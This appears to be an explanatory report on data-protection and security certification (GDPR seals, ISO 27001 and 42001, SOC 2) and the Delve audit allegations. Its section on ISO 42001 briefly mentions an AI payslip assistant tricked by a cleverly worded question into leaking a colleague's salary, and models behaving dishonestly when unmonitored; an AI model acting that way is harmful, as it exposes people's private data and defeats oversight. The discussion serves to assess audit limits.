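The EDPB's public register, *Certification Mechanisms and Data Protection Seals and Marks*, has 17 items, but they are not all separate schemes, because it lists Europrivacy's main criteria and its transfer criteria separately. The register also covers national rules for accrediting certification bodies, and an earlier EDPB copy included such entries for Greece and Germany.

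The French regulator, CNIL, lists 13 schemes in its map *GDPR and Data Protection Act certifications* (2026). One was still awaiting approval, and two certify data protection officers and training providers instead of data processing. That leaves ten, or eleven with EuroPriSe, a European seal for outsourced data handling that appears in the register but not on the map. The other two European seals are Europrivacy and a scheme from the Dutch firm Brand Compliance.

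The EDPB's register lists schemes but not the bodies accredited to use them. In Luxembourg, CNPD (2026) counts three accreditations for the national scheme, GDPR-CARPA, and two for Europrivacy. EY PFS Solutions, part of the accounting group, holds one of each. The certification company DNV also obtained accreditation for Europrivacy, after working with the Italian regulator. In France, CNIL's *List of approved certification mechanisms* (2026) says that nobody can apply for the approved Lexing certificate because no certification body is accredited to issue it.

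Certificates are even harder to count. A Europrivacy certificate becomes valid only when the scheme owner publishes it in an online registry. But the registry shows nothing until a visitor enters at least three characters, so a customer can check one supplier's claim but can't browse the whole list. Known holders include the accounting firm PwC Luxembourg, the Italian AI company Aindo and the security company G4S. Europrivacy's *Happy New Year 2025* (2025) reported the first certificates in 2024, and its *Happy New Year 2026* (2026) reported "many more" in 2025 without giving a number.

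### GDPR-CARPA, a scheme written by a regulator

Luxembourg's regulator, the CNPD, wrote the national scheme with representatives of the audit profession, according to the CNPD's *GDPR-CARPA*. Only statutory audit firms, which are officially approved to audit company accounts, can issue the certificates. They follow ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work other than financial audits, and produce a Type 2 report, which gives an opinion on whether the client's controls worked over a period of time. The auditor therefore has to do more than confirm that a policy exists. The CNPD stresses in *Certification in the field of data protection* (2022) that the auditor is formally responsible for the opinion. As written, this test is much more demanding than the tick-boxes in Nigeria's audit return.

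Luxembourg's GDPR-CARPA certification scheme took more than four years to set up. The CNPD first consulted the public in June 2018 and received the EDPB's opinion on 1 February 2022, according to DLA Piper's *CNPD adopts GDPR-CARPA certification criteria* (2022). On 12 October 2022, it accredited EY PFS Solutions, the first GDPR certification body in Europe. Part of the delay arose because the EDPB did not complete its guidance on certification and accreditation until June 2019. The CNPD helped write that guidance, according to its *Luxembourg becomes the first country to introduce a certification mechanism* (2022).

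EY calls GDPR-CARPA the strongest certification on the European market because the regulator, Luxembourg's CNPD, developed it, owns it and supervises it directly. EY sells the certificates, so it has an interest in making this claim. EY's web page also suggests that companies across the EU can obtain one, but according to the CNPD's leaflet, only organisations established in Luxembourg can.

The regulator's close involvement might also make it hesitate to announce that a certified company had broken the law, though there is no evidence that the CNPD has held back in this way. The CNPD wrote the criteria, accredits the auditors, promotes the certificates and investigates the companies that hold them. In a promotional article in Delano, a CNPD commissioner encouraged companies to get certified. Grant Thornton, another accredited firm, paid for the article through its business club membership.

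At an event covered by I'MTech, the legal scholar Eric Lachaud raised a related worry about competition between regulators' own standards and private ones. Sophie Nerbonne of the French regulator replied that it did not aim "to foreclose the market". Luxembourg's CNPD has since accredited two bodies for Europrivacy, the main rival to its own scheme.

### Europrivacy, a seal for the whole Union

Europrivacy grew out of research partly funded by the European Commission and the Swiss government. Its owner, the European Centre for Certification and Privacy in Luxembourg, maintains the criteria but does not issue certificates or advise applicants. Certification bodies review documents, examine samples, run technical tests and interview staff, and they return every year for a surveillance audit.

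The EDPB approved Europrivacy as the first European seal in October 2022. Certification bodies had to wait until March 2024 for the European association of accreditation bodies to find the scheme suitable for accreditation. In June 2024, about twenty months after the EDPB's approval, PwC Luxembourg announced in *A Europe First* (2024) that it had received the first seal.

Luxembourg had no certification body for Europrivacy at that point, so PwC used TAM Cert, which was accredited elsewhere. Seals are valid in all 30 EEA countries, so companies can look abroad if their own country has no certification body or if they want a lenient one. An applicant turned down at home could try another country, where a different regulator or accreditation body supervises the certification bodies.

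Certification has no standard price. Europrivacy's *Certification Value and Cost* lists a consultant's fee for preparing the application, the certification body's fee, optional software, and a fee for publishing the certificate. A company can avoid the consultant's fee by training its own staff. An optional "Welcome Pack" covers publication of the first two certificates, and later publication fees go to the scheme owner. The owner therefore earns more when certification bodies issue more certificates, regardless of audit quality.

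Europrivacy sometimes promises more in its publicity than the law does. In *New European Data Protection Seal delivered to G4S*, it claims that a seal "ensures effective compliance" through regular audits. Kamara points out that even a properly awarded certificate does not settle whether the holder complies.

### Why has uptake been low?

Businesses told the European Commission that they made little use of certification because developing a scheme was slow and complex. The Commission agreed that regulators should set clearer timelines. Kamara had earlier attributed much of the delay to European regulators' lack of experience with certification and to unclear wording in the GDPR, which does not explain how a "seal" differs from a "mark".

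Codes of conduct offer a rough check on this explanation, because industry groups write them and regulators approve them through a similar process. By 2024 regulators had approved only two EU-wide codes and six national ones, and businesses again complained that approval took a long time. Codes differ from certificates in cost and purpose, so the slow approval they share probably held back both.

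Slow approval explains why no certification was available before 2022, but less of what has happened since. Companies in Luxembourg have been able to apply for GDPR-CARPA since October 2022. Three audit firms held accreditation in early 2026, and more would probably have sought it if demand had been strong. However, Luxembourg is a small country, and the entry requirements may have deterred some firms.

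Cost may also have discouraged applicants, but this is hard to test because certification bodies quote for each job individually. Each certificate covers only particular processing activities, which raises the cost for a company that wants to certify everything it does. Later certificates should cost less than the first, because the company can reuse some of the paperwork. Kamara, Leenes and colleagues list economic considerations among the factors that affect uptake, alongside quality, trust and endorsement by authorities.

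The weak legal reward has probably mattered more since 2022. A certificate might reduce a fine, but it does not give its holder a presumption of compliance. This makes a high price harder to justify, so applicants have to hope that customers will value the certificate.

Many of those customers already accept an ISO certificate. Kamara notes that certification under ISO standards for managing information security and privacy is not GDPR certification, but a purchasing department may not require both. ISO certificates are also international, while eight of the roughly eleven approved GDPR schemes are national. Kamara, Leenes and colleagues found that companies preferred European and international standards to national ones.

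The new transfer certificates could help distinguish between these explanations. They went through the same approval system but offer a more definite legal benefit. If they spread faster than ordinary certificates, the weaker legal benefit of ordinary certificates was probably a large part of the problem. If they don't, the reason may be that companies can already use standard contractual clauses for transfers, which need no outside audit.

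### Did the slow start buy credibility?

Some academics expected little from the beginning. *Why the certification process defined in the General Data Protection Regulation cannot be successful* (Lachaud, 2016) predicted failure two years before the GDPR applied. Lachaud's doctoral thesis, *What could be the contribution of certification to data protection regulation?*, finished in December 2019, was more cautious. It concluded that nobody could yet predict what certification would contribute, or reliably measure it. The 2016 prediction looks right so far if success means wide use, but too strong if it means producing working certificates, which the process now does.

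Other critics feared that weak schemes would spread too easily. *Are GDPR certification schemes the next data transfer disaster?* (2018), a guest article for the digital rights network EDRi, objected that the GDPR allowed schemes with only an indirect link to the national regulator. The EDPB did not approve Europrivacy's transfer criteria until 2026, so companies had little chance to misuse certificates for data transfers.

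Defenders see the delay as necessary for a certificate that people can trust. Ziegler accepts that adopting a common mechanism in 30 countries "took time" but considers the result a powerful instrument. The EDPB's review of a scheme from the German company TÜV NORD gives this argument some support. In July 2025 the EDPB asked for 26 changes to the scheme, according to PPC Land's *European Board requires 26 changes to German data privacy certification*. One criterion referred to another that no longer existed. Others required "sufficient" documentation without defining the word, which would have let a lenient certification body pass almost anyone.

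But that review took only ten weeks from submission to opinion, so careful scrutiny of the criteria does not by itself require the four years that GDPR-CARPA took. Such scrutiny also does not guarantee careful audits, because a certification body can apply good criteria badly.

### What did wide licensing and narrow accreditation cost?

Nigeria licensed more than 300 firms to audit with little proof of competence, while European countries examined applicants' expertise, independence and procedures, and accredited few. Luxembourg restricted its own scheme to firms that already audited company accounts.

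Nigeria got an audit industry quickly, but quality suffered, as its regulator acknowledged when it revoked 19 licences. Europe's problems have mostly been delay and limited coverage. The first European seal arrived six years after the GDPR took effect, and until then companies in most of Europe had no official certificate to buy. French applicants for the Lexing certificate were still waiting in 2026. Having few certification bodies may also keep fees high, which could help keep those bodies honest but makes certificates less affordable for small companies.

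Europe could wait because certification was voluntary. Nigeria had made audits compulsory, so Luxembourg's approach would have created a long queue there. If four firms had each audited 50 organisations a year, they would have needed about 190 years to audit all of the more than 38,000 organisations on Nigeria's register once. A country that wants compulsory audits soon will have to admit auditors before it knows much about them, so it needs to set aside money to recheck their work.

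## What do an ISO certificate and a SOC 2 report establish?

GDPR certificates compete with two better-established documents, an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate and a SOC 2 report. ISO/IEC 27001 is the international standard for managing information security. A hypothetical company called Wrenpay has 150 staff and sells payroll software to other businesses. It runs the software on servers rented from a large cloud provider and has just added an AI assistant that answers employees' questions about their payslips. Its bigger customers have started asking for both an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate and a SOC 2 report.

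### Getting the ISO certificate

ISO 27001 sets requirements for a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal reviews an organisation uses to run its security. Wrenpay first decides how much of its business the system will cover. It can limit the scope to certain departments or locations, as the security firm NVISO's *Reviewing an ISO 27001 certificate* (2020) points out. Wrenpay includes its payroll product and leaves out an old expenses app that few people maintain.

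Leaving something out of scope can be sensible. *ISO 27001 and Right Fit For Risk (RFFR)*, guidance from Australia's employment department (DEWR), tells contractors that use an offshore system for their private business to keep it out of scope, as long as they stop government data from reaching it. An outsider can't easily tell such an exclusion from one that hides a weakness.

Wrenpay then assesses its risks and writes a statement of applicability, which lists the security controls it has adopted and gives reasons for rejecting others. The standard offers 93 controls to choose from. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Let's Go Back to the Basics* notes that a certified organisation may have very few controls if it chooses to live with most of its risks and documents those decisions.

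The Australian department found that contractors' statements sometimes omitted controls it needed, and warned that an audit based on such a statement could not serve its purpose. It now tells contractors to consider the government's own list of controls as well. A customer with enough bargaining power can therefore limit the auditee's choice of controls, but Wrenpay's smaller customers have to accept the controls Wrenpay chose.

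Next, Wrenpay hires a certification body. IAS's *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 9* (2021), a set of slides from an accreditation body, explains the audit rules. Wrenpay must disclose any consultant who helped it prepare. It learns the auditors' names and agrees on the dates in advance, and it can object to an auditor for a valid reason.

The audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditor mainly checks that the required documents exist and that Wrenpay is ready for stage 2. In stage 2, the auditor interviews staff, watches them work and examines records to judge whether the system operates as described.

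Suppose the auditor finds that two former employees still have working accounts. The auditor records a nonconformity, which is a failure to meet a specific requirement, and the evidence for it. Wrenpay must work out the cause itself, because the auditor may not suggest a cause or a solution. How soon Wrenpay can get its certificate depends on how the auditor grades the problem. For a major problem, Wrenpay must close the accounts and prove that it has fixed the underlying process before it gets the certificate. For a minor problem, according to Tamura (2025) in *A Breakdown of the ISO 27001 Certification Process*, it needs only to close the accounts and submit an acceptable plan for fixing the process. The auditor checks the lasting fix a year later.

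Someone who did not carry out the audit makes the final decision on certification. The certificate lasts three years, with a shorter surveillance audit in each of the first two. Tamura, of the audit firm Schellman, explains that these shorter audits cover the management requirements but only a sample of the controls. A full audit takes place before renewal.

The certificate contains little detail. The public directory of the certification body BSI lists a certificate held by D2L, an education software company. The entry names the products in scope and refers to version 3.4 of the statement of applicability, dated 5 June 2026. A school that wanted to know which controls D2L had adopted would need to ask for that statement.

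### How many days does the audit take?

ISO/IEC 27006-1 (ISO, 2024), which sets rules for bodies that certify information security systems, includes a binding annex on audit time. The calculation starts from the number of people who work under the client's control.

*Typical ISO 27001 certification costs*, by the consultancy IT Governance, reproduces the figures from the previous edition, from 2015. A company with 126 to 175 people needed 13 days for its first audit, and the certification body could cut this by 30 per cent, to 9.1 days. IT Governance estimates a daily fee of €400 to €1,250, so 13 days would cost Wrenpay between €5,200 and €16,250.

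The 2024 edition also lets auditors count people who do identical work as a smaller group. If 49 of Wrenpay's staff answer customers' questions, the auditor may count them as seven people, the square root of 49. The headcount used for the audit then falls from 150 to 108. On the 2015 figures, that would reduce the audit to 12 days, with a minimum of 8.4 days.

European Accreditation's *Question 48.6 Audit time determination to ISO/IEC 27006-1:2024* (2024) says that such large reductions suit simple, repetitive work with little effect on the management system. The work of a support agent who can open anyone's salary record probably doesn't qualify, but the certification body makes that judgement and must document its reasons. At the same daily rate, a body that used every reduction could quote 35 per cent less than one that used none.

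The new edition also removed a rule that limited remote work to 30 per cent of on-site audit time, according to TÜV NORD. This suits software companies with little office space, but an auditor working remotely may see only what the client chooses to share on a screen.

### Who checks the certification body?

Wrenpay's certification body answers to an accreditation body, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS). Accreditation bodies recognise one another's work through an international agreement, so a customer in Canada can rely on a certificate from an accredited British certification body. UKAS's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launches as Global ACI* (2026) reports that a merged organisation, Global ACI, took over this agreement for certification from the International Accreditation Forum on 1 January 2026. Global ACI brings together accreditation bodies and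 other interested parties from 142 countries.

This chain lets customers reject certificates from firms that nobody has assessed. It protects them less against a poor audit by an accredited firm. Accreditation assessors examine a certification body's procedures and watch some of its audits, but they don't repeat the audit of Wrenpay.

### Getting the SOC 2 report

For SOC 2, Wrenpay hires a licensed accounting firm instead of a certification body. Wrenpay's managers first write a description of their own system, including its controls. They also sign an assertion that the description is fair and that the controls were suitable and worked. The accountant tests these claims and gives an opinion on them (AICPA, *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations*, 2022).

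The accountant judges the controls against AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020). Wrenpay can choose any combination of the five categories in the title. It could order a report on security alone, although privacy would seem just as relevant because Wrenpay holds the salary and bank details of thousands of people.

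The criteria are general. Many require controls that "meet the entity's objectives", which in a SOC 2 engagement come from the company's promises to customers and its own system requirements. The availability category, for example, sets no minimum level of service. If Wrenpay promises to restore its service within three days of a failure, the accountant assesses whether its controls can achieve that, not whether three days is good enough for a payroll system. The criteria come with more detailed "points of focus", but the accountant need not assess every one. The 2022 update revised those points but not the criteria (Colby, 2023, *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports*).

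Wrenpay must also choose between two types of report. A Type 1 report covers the design of its controls on a single date and gives no opinion on whether they worked. A Type 2 report covers how the controls operated over a period, as under GDPR-CARPA, and describes each test and its result. GCSB's *Independent Assurance Reports* (2025), part of the New Zealand government's security manual, puts the minimum period at six months and says that a Type 1 auditor examines just one item per control.

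An auditor's chance of finding a problem depends heavily on how many items they check. Suppose Wrenpay made 2,000 changes to its software during the year, and 10 per cent of them skipped the required approval. An auditor who examined one change at random would miss the problem 90 per cent of the time. With 25 changes, the chance of missing it falls to about 7 per cent. If only 2 per cent of changes had skipped approval, a sample of 25 would still miss all of them about 60 per cent of the time, even though one unapproved change can be enough to cause a breach.

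The accountant finishes with an opinion. The example of a clean opinion in *What you need to know about the auditor opinion*, by the accounting firm Keiter, begins with the words "in all material respects", so an accountant can give one despite failures they consider minor. Keiter observes that readers generally skip to the opinion. They may then miss failed tests that appear later in the report.

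US accounting firms are supervised through state licensing and peer review, in which another accounting firm examines a selection of their work. The reviewed firm normally chooses and pays its reviewer, so the auditee-pays arrangement applies to peer review too. In the Journal of Accountancy article *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, AICPA vice president Amy Pawlicki warns that accountants who sign ready-made reports without doing the work should expect peer reviewers to find deficiencies. This applies only if the firm is enrolled in peer review, and Pawlicki acknowledges that some signatories may not be.

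### Why is SOC 2 not a certification?

An ISO certification body decides whether a management system conforms to the standard. A SOC 2 engagement produces a report but does not certify the company. Wrenpay's report might cover only security on one day in March, while a competitor's covers all five categories over twelve months. Both companies could still put the same "SOC 2 certified" badge on their websites. Pawlicki objects to such badges because they imply that every company has done the same things.

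AICPA has a commercial reason to insist on the distinction, since only licensed accountants may issue SOC 2 reports. But the distinction is also useful to customers, because a SOC 2 report is valuable mostly for its descriptions of tests, which a badge can't convey. The public usually can't see those descriptions, because AICPA restricts the report to readers who understand the system and its risks. An ISO certificate is easier to show to the public, but it contains far less information.

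Neither document covers Wrenpay's expenses app if the company left it out of scope, even if customers log in to both products with the same password. A SOC 2 report may also leave out the cloud provider's controls, because management can "carve out" a supplier from its description. Wrenpay's customers would then need the cloud provider's report too, and would have to check that the two reports fit together. DEWR found that contractors often relied on certified cloud services without obtaining the certifier's report, and so missed security settings that were their own responsibility.

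An ISO 27001 auditor examines how Wrenpay looks for security flaws in its payroll software and fixes them. The certificate doesn't certify the software itself or establish that the current version is free of flaws. IAS also stresses that a management system audit "is not a legal compliance audit", so Wrenpay could hold a valid certificate while keeping former employees' records for longer than the law allows.

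### What does box-ticking look like?

Stage 2 of an ISO audit and a SOC 2 Type 2 report both require the auditor to check more than documents. An auditor who is only ticking boxes checks nothing else. For each of three common controls, Wrenpay's auditor could either stop at the documents or test the control itself.

| Control | Document check | Test of operation |
|---|---|---|
| Closing the accounts of people who leave | Read the policy that requires closure within a day | Compare the list of leavers with the list of active accounts |
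| Backing up customer data | Look at the backup schedule | Restore one day's data to an empty server and see whether it is complete |
| Approving software changes | Read the procedure that requires a second engineer's approval | Pick changes from the live system and look for an approval dated before release |

Even a test of operation can go wrong if the client supplies the list the auditor samples from. If Wrenpay provides a list of approved changes, every change the auditor picks will have an approval. The auditor needs to sample from the changes made to the live system, which would include any unapproved ones.

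KPMG's *Beyond compliance* (2025) gives customers ways to spot shallow work in a SOC 2 report. Inspecting records and repeating a procedure generally give better evidence than asking staff about it, and vaguely worded tests may mean the auditor didn't adapt them to the client. KPMG sells these audits and is warning buyers about cheaper rivals, so its suggestion that established firms do better work needs independent support. Customers can check the test descriptions without accepting that suggestion.

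Research on other ISO management standards suggests that companies can hold certificates without changing much of what they do. Olivier Boiral's *Corporate Greening Through ISO 14001* (2007) examined nine Canadian organisations certified under the environmental management standard. Daily practice often remained separate from the official system, which served partly to display conformity. Nine case studies cannot establish how common this is.

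*Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards* (Christmann and Taylor, 2006) surveyed companies in China certified under ISO 9000, a quality management standard. How thoroughly the companies applied the standard depended on what their customers wanted, how closely customers monitored them and whether the companies expected customers to punish failures. This fits the earlier argument that strict auditing pays only when relying parties reward it. Neither study covers information security, where technical controls may be easier to verify than environmental or quality practices.

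Defenders of documentation can reply that a written process is a real first step. Before Wrenpay wrote its policy on leavers, perhaps nobody was responsible for closing their accounts, and a manager who had to name someone may have noticed the gap. Documents also make later failures easier to trace. If a former employee steals salary data, investigators can see who should have closed the account and whether the auditor had already raised the problem. ISO's rules help by requiring auditors to record the evidence for each nonconformity and clients to analyse its cause.

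This is a good argument for keeping records, but it supports a weaker claim than customers usually read into a certificate. It is also strongest for people who can get the records. The certification body owns the audit report, and a customer who has seen only the certificate can't trace anything.

### What does ISO 42001 add for AI?

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, applies the same approach to organisations that develop, provide or use AI. It requires an AI policy, assigned responsibilities, a risk assessment and an assessment of how AI systems may affect people and society. As with ISO 27001, the organisation chooses the scope and writes a statement of applicability. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for the bodies that audit against ISO/IEC 42001, including competence in AI. The competence requirement is useful because an experienced security auditor may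 know little about how to test a model.

Suppose Wrenpay wants an ISO 42001 certificate for its payslip assistant, and one serious risk is that a cleverly worded question could make the assistant reveal a colleague's salary. An auditor could ask whether Wrenpay had identified this risk, who was responsible for it, how the company tested the assistant and what it did about failures. The auditor could also inspect the test records. But the standard does not require auditors to run their own attacks on the assistant, and it sets no maximum rate at which the assistant may leak salaries.

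The same limit applies to the companies that build the most capable models. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced in January 2025 that it had obtained ISO 42001 certification. Such a certificate is evidence that a developer has a system for managing AI risks. It doesn't establish that a particular model will refuse to help with a cyberattack or behave honestly when it isn't being monitored, which someone has to find out by testing the model.

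A management standard has an advantage when products change quickly. Wrenpay might replace the model behind its assistant several times between yearly audits. A good testing procedure would apply to each new version, whereas a test result for the old model might no longer hold. But the procedure protects users only if Wrenpay follows it each time, and the auditor will probably check only some of the changes.

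SOC 2 has no separate category for AI, but parts of it apply. The security criteria can cover who has access to the model and its data. Confidentiality and privacy can cover what happens to the payslips that employees upload. Processing integrity comes closest to covering how the assistant behaves. It concerns whether processing is complete, valid and accurate enough to meet the company's objectives.

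However, Wrenpay can leave that category out, and if it includes it, the accountant still works from Wrenpay's own commitments. The accountant can test a promise that the assistant will calculate overtime correctly, but has very little to test in a promise of "helpful answers". If Wrenpay rents the model from another company, it may also be able to carve out that supplier's controls, so the report would not cover how the supplier trained or tested the model.

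## What happens when auditors compete on price and speed?

Wrenpay could look for an accounting firm itself, but many software companies now start with a compliance software vendor. The vendor sells a subscription that helps them prepare for SOC 2, ISO 27001 and similar checks, and often finds them an auditor. The software can save auditors a lot of work, but a small audit firm can come to depend on one vendor for most of its clients.

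### How did software vendors change the SOC 2 market?

| Task | Without a vendor | With a vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the auditor | The client asks around and compares offers | The vendor refers the client to a firm it works with |
| Writing policies | The client or its consultant writes them | The client adapts the vendor's templates |
| Gathering evidence | The client sends screenshots and spreadsheets | The software pulls data from the client's systems |
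| Testing and giving an opinion | The accounting firm | The accounting firm |
| Finding the auditor's next client | The auditor's own sales work and reputation | The vendor's next referral |

By February 2026 there were dozens of these vendors, according to *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility* in the AICPA's magazine, the Journal of Accountancy. Some promise results in weeks or even hours. A company starting from nothing cannot honestly get a Type 2 report in hours, whatever software it uses, though a Type 1 report can come much sooner than a Type 2.

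Most vendors are not accounting firms, so they can't sign a SOC 2 report. Instead, they have built networks of accounting firms and refer customers to them. These firms are often small and sometimes have operations overseas. Some of the marketing for these referrals mentions thousands of reports a year.

A few vendors have brought the auditor in-house. Thoropass sells compliance software and also has its own accounting practice, which assigns an auditor on the first day. Its customers have reported finishing SOC 2 audits up to 60 per cent faster, according to *Thoropass*, a promotional profile by YesPress. The arrangement is convenient for the client, but the auditor has to judge evidence that its own company's software collected.

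Reliable figures on SOC 2 prices are scarce. Journal of Accountancy reports "intense fee pressures" on mid-sized audit firms but gives no amounts. ComplianceHub.Wiki, a compliance news site, tells customers to be suspicious of any supplier that obtained SOC 2, ISO 27001 and a certification for US health privacy law together for less than $15,000 in under 60 days. If Wrenpay buys software and an audit for a single fee, it also can't see the audit's price or how much of the fee pays for testing.

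### Who can take away the auditor's business?

Suppose a small accounting firm audits 200 companies that pay equal fees. If each company found the firm on its own, then by Gelter and Gurrea-Martínez's rule the firm has ample reason to refuse an improper request from one of them, even if that annoys the client, because it has 199 others.

If one software vendor refers all 200 of an audit firm's clients, the firm is in much the same position as an auditor with a single client. The vendor has promised these clients a quick, clean report, which is hard to deliver if the auditor keeps finding problems. If the vendor sends its customers elsewhere, the firm could lose all its business at once.

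The vendor can also find a lenient auditor more easily than any client can. Wrenpay buys one SOC 2 audit a year and has little basis for comparing firms, while a vendor sees hundreds of audits and knows which firms ask difficult questions. The vendor could use the same knowledge to drop careless auditors, and would have good reason to if its clients' customers rejected careless reports.

The AICPA's professional rules already cover some of this. The Journal of Accountancy warns that people could question an auditor's independence if the auditor accepts an unrealistic deadline or if the vendor promises clients a favourable outcome. A firm can also be liable for false claims a vendor makes on its behalf. But most vendors are not accountants, so these rules don't apply to them.

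### What has the AICPA done?

The February article was mainly a warning, quoting four accountants from the AICPA's SOC 2 working group who feared that cheap, fast reports would damage trust in the good ones. Terry O'Brien of the audit firm Schellman described reports that were identical apart from the client's logo. Another concern was that rushed auditors rely too much on the client's answers to their questions. The AICPA was also exploring a "SOC Quality Center", which could give participating firms a badge.

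In May 2026 the AICPA went further and issued guidance for the accountants who review other firms' work. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* explains that reviewing a single SOC 2 file is often not enough. If a firm has copied one report for all its clients, a reviewer who opens only one copy may find it complete and well organised, and has nothing to compare it with.

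Reviewers should now ask how the firm uses outside software and whether its timelines are reasonable. If the answers worry them, they may pull several files, often about five, from different partners and compare them with one another and with the previous year's. Identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests suggest the firm did not adapt its work to each client. The reviewers will then probably call the engagements "nonconforming", which means they fall short of professional standards in a material way. The firm may have to change its quality procedures or let an outsider review its finished work.

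The AICPA also planned, from 1 June, to contact review team leaders early if the firm due for review does SOC 2 work. In some cases, a specialist will recheck the reviewer's conclusion.

Having reviewers compare several of an auditor's reports is an inexpensive way to raise the chance of catching a careless auditor, and it doesn't depend on a breach or a whistleblower. It works best against crude copying. If a vendor used software to reword each report, reviewers would need to look at the underlying evidence to discover that nobody ran the tests. The reviewed firm also normally chooses and pays its reviewer.

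### What did the anonymous author allege about Delve?

Delve, founded in 2023, sold compliance software to start-ups and promised to get them through audits in days. Inc. put its value at $300 million. On 19 March 2026 an anonymous customer writing as DeepDelver accused it of faking compliance. The accusation (DeepDelver 2026, *Delve*) relied on the customer's own experience and on a leaked spreadsheet that linked to hundreds of draft audit reports.

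The first allegation was that the reports were nearly identical. Of the 494 SOC 2 reports in the leak, 493 had the same sentence about security software on staff devices, and almost all had the same grammatical mistakes. One client had written its own detailed description of its systems, but the tests and conclusions in its report still matched those in the other reports.

The author also alleged that Delve wrote the auditor's conclusions before any auditor had seen the evidence. Some drafts already contained the auditor's tests, the results and a final opinion, while the client's signature, company description and network diagram were still blank.

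All 259 Type 2 reports stated that no customer had left during the period, so the auditor could not test whether the client deleted departing customers' data. Even if each company had only a 2 per cent chance of losing a customer in that time, independently of the others, the chance that none did would be about 0.5 per cent.

DeepDelver also alleged that Delve supplied fake evidence. Its software offered customers minutes of board meetings that had never happened, along with ready-made risk assessments and security exercises, each of which they could accept with a click. When some employees at the author's company missed their security training and device checks, Delve allegedly recorded them as having passed.

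The price in the story comes from one negotiation, in which Delve first asked the author's company for $15,000 and came down to $13,000 on the call. When the company said it was considering a competitor, Delve cut the price to $6,000 and added ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a system. Spending the whole fee on the penetration test would have covered only $30 an hour and left nothing for the software or either audit. According to the author, the test never took place, and Delve said an automated scan was enough.

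The author also asked an audit firm that Delve used for ISO 27001 about its prices. After haggling, one of the firm's directors offered both audits for less than $2,000. At the lowest daily rate in IT Governance's estimate, that would pay for between four and five days of an auditor's time. Some auditors in India, where the author says the firm really operates, may charge less, so the price alone doesn't prove that nobody did the work.

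### How strong is the evidence?

The author admits that their company adopted policies it knew were inaccurate and kept quiet when the software gave false answers to a customer's security questions. These admissions make the account somewhat more believable because people rarely invent such things about themselves, though an anonymous author risks less by admitting them.

The count of 494 probably overstates the number of real clients, since the author shows that some entries in the spreadsheet were tests, with company names such as "sdf". The files were also drafts, and Delve had told one client that a draft was just a starting point. The identical wording would matter much less if auditors later rewrote the drafts after doing their own tests. But the author compared drafts with finished reports for several companies and found no difference except the auditor's signature. Someone with access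 to all the finished reports could check fairly quickly whether the same is true of the rest.

### What did Delve answer?

Delve's first public defence was that it did not act as an auditor. Infinity Compliance reports that the company said "We have never signed an audit report" and that independent auditors reviewed the evidence. According to Inc., Delve attributed the similarities to standard industry templates. Templates could well explain similar policies and descriptions, but they are a poor explanation for identical test results. Delve's statement that it never signed a report also did not address the author's accusation, which was that Delve wrote the reports.

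About two weeks later, chief executive Karun Kaushik conceded more in a second statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, writing that the company had grown quickly and "fell short" of its own standard. He said Delve was removing some audit firms from its network, offering customers free new audits and penetration tests, and stopping any automation that involved audit work. It would also make clear that its templates for board meetings and risk assessments were only starting points.

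These changes suggest that Delve had found problems with some of its auditors and with how its software fed into audits, but they are not an admission that it invented evidence or wrote auditors' conclusions.

Kaushik also alleged that an attacker had bought Delve's product under false pretences, stolen the data and launched a smear campaign with fabricated claims and selective screenshots. In an earlier email to customers, which DeepDelver reproduces, Kaushik had blamed human error for making the spreadsheet public. Both accounts could be true, since someone may have copied a file that Delve had exposed by mistake. But how the reports became public has little bearing on whether they were honest.

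### What has anyone else established?

By early December 2026, no court, regulator or professional body was known to have ruled on whether Delve or its auditors faked reports. The AICPA's May guidance describes the same pattern of identical reports but does not name Delve.

Investors and customers acted sooner. TechDaily's *Controversy Surrounds Compliance Startup Delve* reports that the start-up investor Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory, and that Delve's chief operating officer said the two had "parted ways". Insight Partners, which had led a $32 million funding round, took down posts about its investment and later restored the main one. Inc. reports that Lovable, Wispr Flow and 11x announced moves to rival platforms. This is good evidence that Delve lost people's confidence, but investors and customers can leave because of bad publicity without knowing who is right.

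A lawsuit in Texas may produce more evidence. In March 2026 attackers stole the credentials used to publish LiteLLM, a widely used piece of software, and released two infected versions. Mercor, which recruits experts to help train AI models, confirmed it was among the victims. An amended complaint of 5 April named Mercor, Delve and LiteLLM's developer as defendants. It included Delve because LiteLLM had obtained its SOC 2 report and ISO 27001 certificate through Delve. LiteLLM has since announced it will recertify through Vanta, a rival vendor.

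ComplianceHub.Wiki stresses that the allegations in the lawsuit are unproven. The complaint repeats the figure of 494 reports from the leak, so it does not independently support it. Mercor itself was not a Delve customer. The plaintiffs would also have to connect a poor audit to the theft, and even a careful auditor might not have prevented the theft.

In another case, TechCrunch's *Another customer of troubled startup Delve suffered a big security incident* confirmed that Delve had handled certifications for Context AI. Two incidents among hundreds of customers provide little evidence about whether Delve's customers were less secure than similar companies.

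Some of those customers may have been secure. Scape's *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026) argued that its controls existed independently of Delve, and that the doubt was about whether anyone had verified them properly. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't help Scape's customers much, because they were relying on the verification.

### Does competition make checkers more lenient?

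Delve is one company, and the main allegations against it remain disputed. Two older markets with far more data provide better evidence on competition.

In New York State, drivers pay private garages to test their cars' emissions. The drivers usually want a pass, and the people who breathe the exhaust have no say. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more rivals nearby passed cars at considerably higher rates. They were also more likely to lose a customer after failing their car, which helps explain the leniency. New garages seem to have used leniency to win their first customers.

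State rules limited what garages could charge, so they had little room to compete on price and competed partly on leniency. A minimum fee for SOC 2 audits might therefore do less than its supporters hope. It would pay for more hours of work, but auditors could still compete by finding fewer problems. The study compares garages that face different amounts of competition, so other differences between neighbourhoods might explain some of the result.

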